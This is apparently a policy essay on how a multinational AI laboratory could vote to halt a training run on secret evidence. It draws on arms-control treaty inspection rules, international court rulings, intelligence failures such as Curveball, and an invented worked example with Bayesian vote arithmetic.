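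The Convention's record is more surprising, because a state needs so little support to get an inspection. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and calls the choice of one target questionable. A search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accusers, and governments may avoid the procedure partly for that reason and partly for fear of exposing intelligence. The OPCW's figures can't show how much either mattered.

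This record is some evidence that members would not flood a joint laboratory with halt requests, since a right that is easy to use may still go unused. But a state gains little from inspecting an innocent rival's chemical plant, whereas a member whose national AI programme is behind could gain a lot from delaying the joint one.

### Who has to do the persuading

The test ban negotiators argued for a long time over what should happen if the council could not agree. Under a "red light" system, an inspection would proceed unless the council stopped it. Under a "green light" system, an inspection would need the council's approval, and some governments wanted approval to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. According to FAS, the negotiators compromised on 30 votes, which allowed them to finish the treaty.

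This choice decides who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A state that wants a nuclear inspection has to persuade 30 governments, so it is under pressure to reveal more of its evidence. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments call the request frivolous, abusive or clearly out of scope, and a request based on thin evidence may be none of these.

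The Convention can require so little, and let an easy default partly replace disclosure, because the inspectors collect new evidence. If the original tip was wrong, their report may well show it, and everyone can read the report without learning who supplied the tip.

A halt lacks this advantage because stopping a training run gives the panel time to investigate but does not by itself show whether the model is dangerous or whether a rival has a hidden data centre. It also imposes a loss on every member, including those nobody has accused. A challenge inspection can last no more than 84 hours without the inspected state's agreement, while a halt to deal with a serious danger might last for months.

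There is also a good argument for making it easy to halt work. Engineers can save a training run and resume it later, so a mistaken halt loses the laboratory time, money and possibly its lead over outside competitors. But if the run produces a model that somebody steals and uses against power stations, nobody can undo the damage. This supports an easy halt at the beginning, when little has been lost and the members know least. The argument is much less persuasive after two months of idle computers and an inconclusive investigation.

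The voting rule could therefore change over time, as it does under the test ban treaty. After the council approves an inspection, the inspectors report within 25 days and carry on unless a majority votes to stop them. Extending the inspection beyond 60 days, or drilling for radioactive samples, needs a majority in favour. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, overruling them takes two thirds of the council.

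A joint laboratory could start with a brief halt that takes effect automatically unless most members object. The halt would end on a fixed date unless enough members voted to extend it, and by then they would have the panel's first conclusions. The panel could also recommend ending the halt early, which would happen unless a large majority disagreed. The member seeking the halt would have to provide more proof at each stage, as the burden on the others grew.

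### The arithmetic of a small laboratory

These thresholds would be hard to meet in a group of nine, the number of founders in Forethought's plan. Suppose each founder has one vote, but the halting member and the member it accuses are excluded. That leaves seven voters. Three quarters of all nine members is 6.75, so blocking a halt would require all seven. The test ban threshold, 30 of 51, is about 59%, which rounds up to six of nine. A halt under that rule would need six of the seven, so any two of them could prevent it by abstaining.

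Forethought's weighted votes make matters worse, because the United States would hold 52%. If it requested a halt and could not vote on it, the other founders would have at most 48%. They could not reach the 75% needed to stop the halt. Under the approval rule, they could not reach the 59% needed to pass it, even if they all supported it. If another founder made the request, no threshold above 48% could be met without American votes.

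The members could avoid this by giving each member one vote on a halt, instead of weighting votes by share, and by setting the threshold as a proportion of those allowed to vote. With seven voters, a two-thirds threshold would require five votes. The United States might refuse, since it would lose much of the control its money had bought. In that case the others should at least understand that they cannot halt work over American objections, however strong the evidence.

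The founders also need to state plainly, in advance, who may vote. The test ban treaty allows the two states in dispute to take part in the council's discussion "without voting", which appears to mean that neither votes. But the commentary in FAS explains the provision as a way to let states without a council seat speak. A council member accused of a test might use that explanation to claim that it keeps its vote.

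### What a refusal to show evidence can prove

Voters will wonder whether a member that withholds evidence has something to hide. Lawyers use the term "adverse inference" for the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. International courts draw such inferences cautiously.

In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld its naval orders from the International Court of Justice. The case began in October 1946, when mines between Albania and a Greek island badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain took Albania to the court, and Albania replied that the warships had violated its sovereignty by entering its waters. The orders could have shown whether the ships had come in peace or to intimidate. The court drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal to produce them and looked instead at what the ships had done. It noted evidence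 that their guns were in the normal peacetime position, and found that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

In the same judgment, the court treated Albania's silence about the mines differently. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but the court reasoned that a state controls the evidence on its own territory, so a state harmed there may rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as it leaves no reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts sent by the court found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

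In both cases, the court relied on other evidence rather than treating silence as proof. That evidence favoured Britain on the passage and counted against Albania on the mines. A review panel could do the same when an accused member refuses a visit to a suspected data centre. If the panel already has records of electricity use and chip deliveries that point to a training run, it can give them more weight because only the accused member could explain them.

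Trade judges have said they can hold a government's refusal to share evidence against it. In the dispute over aircraft subsidies that Brazil brought against Canada in 1998, Canada withheld details of some aircraft financing from the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it considered the panel's procedure for protecting business secrets inadequate. The panel did not infer that the details would have hurt Canada's case. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld that decision in 1999, but said that panels could draw such an adverse inference and that it might well have done so itself. However, Carnegie and Carson use this dispute as an example of a government withholding information that could have helped to clear it. If they are right, an adverse inference might have been wrong.

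Voters can learn from a member's refusal to share evidence only if an honest member would have shared it. If the only way to share an intercepted message is to read it aloud to nine governments, a truthful member and a bluffing one will both refuse, and voters learn very little. If the laboratory has a secure vault, a trusted panel and a way to read the file in the halting member's own building, a truthful member has much less reason to refuse, so a refusal is more suspicious. The exception is hazardous technical detail, which a careful government might withhold even from a laboratory with these safeguards.

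If the halting member withholds an intercept, voters can ignore the intercept and judge the request on everything else. They should assume that the intercept is bad only if the panel asked for something specific, the member had a safe way to provide it, and the member gave no good reason for refusing.

### When a state says "national security"

A member that halts work may argue that only it can judge its own security. Russia made a similar argument at the WTO in *Russia: Traffic in Transit*, decided in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about restrictions on its road and rail freight crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia relied on an exception that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the words "it considers" left the panel nothing to review.

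The panel rejected Russia's argument but still ruled in its favour. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and readily found one because relations between the countries had collapsed in 2014 and the United Nations General Assembly had recognised the armed conflict. Russia could largely define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith. The panel then asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect those interests. It added that a state must explain its security interests more fully when the emergency is less like a war.

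Later panels rejected some claims under this test. In 2020 one accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after it broke off relations with Qatar, and that this could justify stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a television pirate that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and against a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", because the situations the United States described were not grave enough to count as emergencies.

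The United States denied that the WTO could review its security decisions at all. It appealed the rulings to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeals left the rulings without legal force. A joint laboratory would have the same problem if a powerful member refused to accept the panel's view, although the laboratory would at least control some of the computers.

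The laboratory's members could borrow the structure of the Russian case. The panel would decide whether the facts behind the request were true, and the halting member could decide how much risk it would accept. The panel would then check that the halt was sensibly connected to the danger. If a rival is using the laboratory's results in a hidden programme, it makes sense to stop sharing those results, but closing an unrelated project on medical software would need a separate explanation.

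A member that wants to halt work should not get as much deference as the WTO exception gives a state. The exception covers a state's own actions, such as closing its own roads. The member would also be stopping other people's work, so it has a weaker claim to judge what is necessary.

### When the halting member submits no file

The halting member may refuse to show its evidence to anyone, even the panel. It might warn that a training run is dangerous but say that it cannot explain why. The other members could then refuse the halt, accept a short one, or take the member's word and stop for as long as it asks.

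Refusing to act on evidence that most members have not seen is the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. The member has a vault, a panel and the option of keeping the file at home. If it will use none of them, the others cannot tell whether its warning is sincere or tactical. For example, when the United States accused China of nuclear testing, President Trump had already announced that America would resume its own tests. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a "fabrication of pretexts", Liang reports. The accusation might have been both true and convenient, and no outsider could tell from the speech whether it was true. It would be just as hard to tell whether a member wanted to halt the joint laboratory's work so that its own companies could catch up.

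But a strict rule of ignoring every warning that comes without a file would fail in some of the most serious cases. The best-placed informant may be one of three people who know about a hidden project, so any file could get the informant killed. A responsible government may refuse to write down the most dangerous training method for anybody. Under such a rule, the laboratory would hear mainly about dangers that are safe to describe. A government that expects to be ignored may also stop giving warnings and act alone, by withdrawing its staff or cutting the power to a data centre on its territory.

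Members have some reason to accept a government's word about evidence they have not seen. Close allies often do this, and a government with a long record of accurate warnings has earned some trust. But if one government's word were enough to impose a long halt, every member would effectively have a veto. Members would also trust some governments more than others. They would probably stop work on a warning from Britain but dispute the same warning from China.

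A short halt is the best of the three options in most cases. A halt of about three days would be enough to save the training run, restrict access to the model and let the panel look for the danger itself. The halting member could help the panel by naming a general subject, such as cyberattacks or a particular stage of training, without saying how it knows. If the panel found something in its own tests, the members would have evidence that did not depend on the secret. If it found nothing, the run would resume unless the halting member produced a file or persuaded enough of the others to extend the halt.

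The time lost to halts called without evidence is easy to limit. If each of nine members may call one three-day halt a year, the laboratory can lose at most 27 days, or about 7% of the year. Allies could still call their halts one after another, so the rules should require a gap between halts and bar a second halt on the same grounds. The rules should also let members vote to end a halt early, perhaps by three quarters of those eligible, if the request was clearly made in bad faith.

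A penalty for abuse would discourage stunts, but it could also discourage honest warnings. Under the Convention, the council decides separately whether the accused state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right, so an accuser can be wrong without being at fault. If the accuser did abuse its right, the council considers making it pay some of the costs. The test ban treaty also allows its council to suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, according to the text published by the CTBTO. A laboratory could take away a member's no-evidence halts for a few years if it found bad faith. It should still let the member request a halt with a file, because a government that has lied once may still be the first to notice a real danger.

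Three days will sometimes be too short. A panel that does not know what to look for may test the model thoroughly and still miss the one prompt that reveals the danger, and the halting member may still be unable to say more. The others could then restart a run that a government insists is dangerous, or stop indefinitely without being told why. They could also compromise by restarting in stages, training for a week at a time with new tests in between, or by continuing on a smaller model. Either compromise would give the halting member more time to find evidence it can share, and the others might accept the disruption.

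## A worked example from sealed finding to vote

Suppose a joint laboratory with nine members has half-trained a new model. Testers from one member, Arvia, find that the model can take control of power-station equipment. A week later, Arvia's intelligence service intercepts messages in which officials of another member, Belmora, discuss copying the model and using it to black out a neighbouring country. Arvia asks for a halt. The countries, events and figures in this example are invented, except those credited to a named source.

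The laboratory pauses the training run for 72 hours as soon as Arvia asks. During that time the review panel examines the sealed file and the special advocates contest it. The seven members other than Arvia and Belmora then vote on extending the halt by 30 days.

### Is the file worth submitting?

Arvia values the halt at 100 units. It guesses it has a 20% chance of getting it if it sends only an open summary, and a 70% chance if it also lets the panel check the file. Submitting the file therefore gains Arvia an average of 50 units, before counting the risk of a leak. If the file leaked, Belmora could work out how Arvia had read the messages, and Arvia would lose 200 units. Submitting is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 50/200, or 25%.

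To estimate that chance, Arvia counts twelve readers: five panel members, two advocates, an engineer for each advocate, the disclosure judge and two staff of the receiving office. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

That may be optimistic, because one careless reader can pass the material to many others. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) covers a case in which an inspector's unofficial assessment of the chemical attack in Douma appeared on a website in 2019. Investigators found that the inspector, who had signed a secrecy agreement, had shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. He had also given outside professors a USB drive containing material from the organisation's most secret category. The investigators interviewed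 29 people but could not establish who gave the assessment to the website.

Arvia could also submit the capability finding and withhold the intercepted messages. Its engineers have already repaired the weak points in its grid, so a leak of the test report would now do little harm. If the finding alone would raise the chance of a halt to 45%, the messages add only the last 25 percentage points, so they are worth submitting only if the chance of a leak is below 12.5%. At 11%, Arvia narrowly decides to submit everything, but with two more readers it would have withheld the messages. The 25% limit is right for an all-or-nothing choice, but a careful government would calculate the limit for each item separately.

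### What each participant sees

Before the open summary goes out, the receiving office saves the model, copies the access logs and suspends everyone's access.

| Hour (invented) | Arvia | Belmora | Panel, advocates and disclosure judge | The seven voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Arvia deposits the file | Its own file | Only that the run has paused | The whole file | Only that the run has paused |
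| 4: The office sends the summary | The summary | The summary, including the claim that its officials plan to copy the model this month | The whole file | The summary |
| 28: Belmora's reply is due | The open part of the reply | Its own reply, but not the messages | The full reply and supporting records | The open part of the reply |
| 54: The panel finishes its work | The draft report, to check it for secrets | Nothing new | The repeated test, the logs and the messages | Nothing new |
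| 60: The reports go out | The panel's conclusions and the advocates' statements | The same | The same, and the whole file | The same as Arvia and Belmora |
| 72: The members vote | The result | The result | The result | The result |

Belmora has only 24 hours to reply. The test ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) gives an accused state up to 72 hours to explain itself before the council decides on an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows ten days to answer an ordinary request for clarification. Either limit would leave the panel no time to check the answer before this vote.

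Belmora replies that its officials were planning a defensive exercise, and supplies the schedule. The panel repeats Arvia's test and gets 12 successes in 20 trials, compared with one for the previous model. The access logs show that Belmora's staff had twice asked for a copy of the half-trained model, which fits both Belmora's account and Arvia's.

The panel unanimously confirms that the model has the ability and concludes, by four votes to one, that Belmora planned to use it in an attack. The dissenter thinks the messages are suspiciously complete because they mention the target, the method and the date within a single afternoon.

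### What an undecided voter should believe

Corland, one of the seven voters, thinks tighter access rules could deal with the model's ability if nobody were planning to use it. For Corland, "the danger" therefore means that the ability and Belmora's plan are both real. Before the request, it put the chance of this at 10%.

Corland thinks Arvia would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.3 if there were no danger, either by mistake or because Arvia wanted a delay. The panel would confirm a real danger with probability 0.85 and a false one with probability 0.10.

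Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new belief. In words, imagine a large number of cases like this one, discard those in which the evidence would not have appeared, and see what share of the rest involve a real danger. Starting with 10,000 cases:

| Invented cases remaining | Danger is real | No danger | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Arvia raises the alarm | 900 | 2,700 | 25% |
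| The panel then confirms | 765 | 270 | 74% |
| The panel confirms, but its false-confirmation rate is 0.50 | 765 | 1,350 | 36% |

The panel should give voters the sum in this form. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that about 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities, and about 24% when given counts. People experienced with evidence can also get them wrong. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which most doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the figures they had been given implied about 8%. Since most people fail even with counts, the panel should do the arithmetic and let each government change the inputs.

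The calculation assumes that the alarm and the panel's verdict are independent, given whether the danger is real. If there is no danger, whatever misled Arvia must not change the panel's chance of confirming one by mistake. Planted evidence breaks this assumption, because the same forged messages could fool both Arvia and the panel.

Arvia could have passed on a forgery made by someone else. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) records that the United States got the false Niger documents from a foreign government, then gave them to the IAEA with a warning that it was unsure of them.

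The last row of the table shows the result if planted evidence raises the panel's false-confirmation rate from 0.10 to 0.50. The 0.50 rate is right if Corland thinks a forger would be behind every false alarm. If it suspects forgery in only a quarter of them, the average rate is 0.20 and its belief should be about 59%.

Corland still has to decide how strong its belief in the danger must be to justify a halt. It assigns a loss of 1 to a needless halt and 2 to a missed danger. The threshold is the loss from a needless halt divided by the sum of the two losses, or 1/(1 + 2), so Corland supports a halt if its belief is above one third. At 74% the choice is easy. At 36% it still favours a halt, but the expected losses are almost equal, at 0.64 for halting and 0.72 for continuing. Corland would change its vote only if the panel's false-confirmation rate exceeded about 57%.

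Other governments will weigh the costs differently. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate health students to weigh the harms of treating patients needlessly against those of failing to treat them. On the same decision about HIV drugs, one group's average threshold was 24% and another's was about 42%, even after the second group had discussed its answers and tried again. Those groups had no money at stake, so nine governments would probably differ more.

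### The same votes under two defaults

Four of the other voters reason as Corland does. Hollin's companies are counting on the finished model, so it considers a needless halt four times as bad as a missed danger and won't support a halt unless the probability of danger is at least 80%. Istmar distrusts Arvia and initially put that probability at only 1%, which the evidence raises to about 20%. It abstains whatever the panel reports because it doesn't want to offend either side.

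With seven voters, keeping the halt takes six votes under the test ban treaty's approval rule, while ending it takes all seven under the Chemical Weapons Convention's blocking rule.

| What the voters learn (invented) | Corland's belief | For / against / abstaining | Approval rule | Blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Arvia has raised the alarm | 25% | 0 / 6 / 1 | Run resumes | Halt continues |
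| The panel confirms the danger | 74% | 5 / 1 / 1 | Run resumes | Halt continues |
| The panel does not confirm it | 5% | 0 / 6 / 1 | Run resumes | Halt continues |

The evidence changes five votes but doesn't change the result under either rule. Under the approval rule, Hollin and Istmar can defeat a halt that everyone else wants. Under the blocking rule, Istmar's abstention keeps the laboratory idle for a month even if no voter believes the warning. If four votes were enough to approve or block a halt, it would continue under either rule when the panel confirmed the danger and end when the panel did not.

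Arvia raises the alarm in 3,600 of the 10,000 imagined cases. If these voting patterns held every time, the approval rule would miss all 900 real dangers, at a total cost of 1,800 based on Corland's costs. The blocking rule would miss none but impose 2,700 needless halts, at a cost of 2,700. Following the panel's verdict would lead to 270 needless halts and 135 missed dangers, at a cost of 540.

The approval rule beats the blocking rule here only because Corland rates a missed danger as twice as bad as a needless halt. The blocking rule would be better if a missed danger were more than three times as bad, which seems likely for a model that can disable power grids.

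The blocking rule also weakens Arvia's reason to submit the file. Suppose Arvia expected an 80% chance of a halt without the file and 95% with it. The file would then be worth only 15 units, and Arvia would gain by submitting it only if the chance of a leak were below 7.5%. At 11%, Arvia would withhold the file, and the panel would have much less to examine.

A consensus rule would be stricter than either of these. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and can act only by consensus. If the invented laboratory required consensus among its seven voters, Hollin could end the halt by itself.

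### A mistaken confirmation

Suppose the laboratory uses the blocking rule and the halt continues. Belmora's advocate keeps asking for the messages' dates, and on day 12 the disclosure judge agrees to release two. Belmora then produces hospital records showing that the supposed author was under anaesthetic when one of the messages was sent. The panel reopens the case and concludes that a government outside the laboratory wrote the messages and sent them over a channel it knew Arvia was monitoring. The forger had heard about Belmora's exercise and built the story around it.

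The panel had given too much weight to two facts. Belmora's requests for the model came from the real exercise that the forger had copied, so they only appeared to support the messages. The repeated test showed only that an attack would work if somebody tried it.

American officials made a similar mistake before the invasion of Iraq. In December 2002 a CIA official wrote that contractors had confirmed the design of the mobile weapons laboratories described by the defector Curveball, adding "it works". Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that the official was apparently referring to drawings by a contractor's graphic artists, who had based them on the CIA's own ideas about what equipment such a vehicle would need. Apparently nobody built one, and even a working vehicle would not have shown that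 Iraq had any.

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that only one American official had met the defector known as Curveball, and that German intelligence would not let the CIA see the original transcripts of his interviews. Colin Powell nevertheless told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

In the invented case, Arvia acted honestly, so the laboratory has no reason to penalise it. The other members will still trust its next warning less. If they now think Arvia would raise the alarm in 60% of cases where there is no danger, up from 30%, its warning alone would raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to only 14%.

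The capability finding is still true, and the members must decide how to respond to it without the accusation against Belmora. Baker and colleagues suggest responses to ambiguous evidence, including a request for clarification, a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a precautionary pause. They warn that a pause could have a high economic cost. The members could resume training, keep access to the model locked and have the panel investigate the capability further.

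Arvia also has to revise the value of 200 units it had placed on the secrecy of its interception, because the forger had known about the channel all along.
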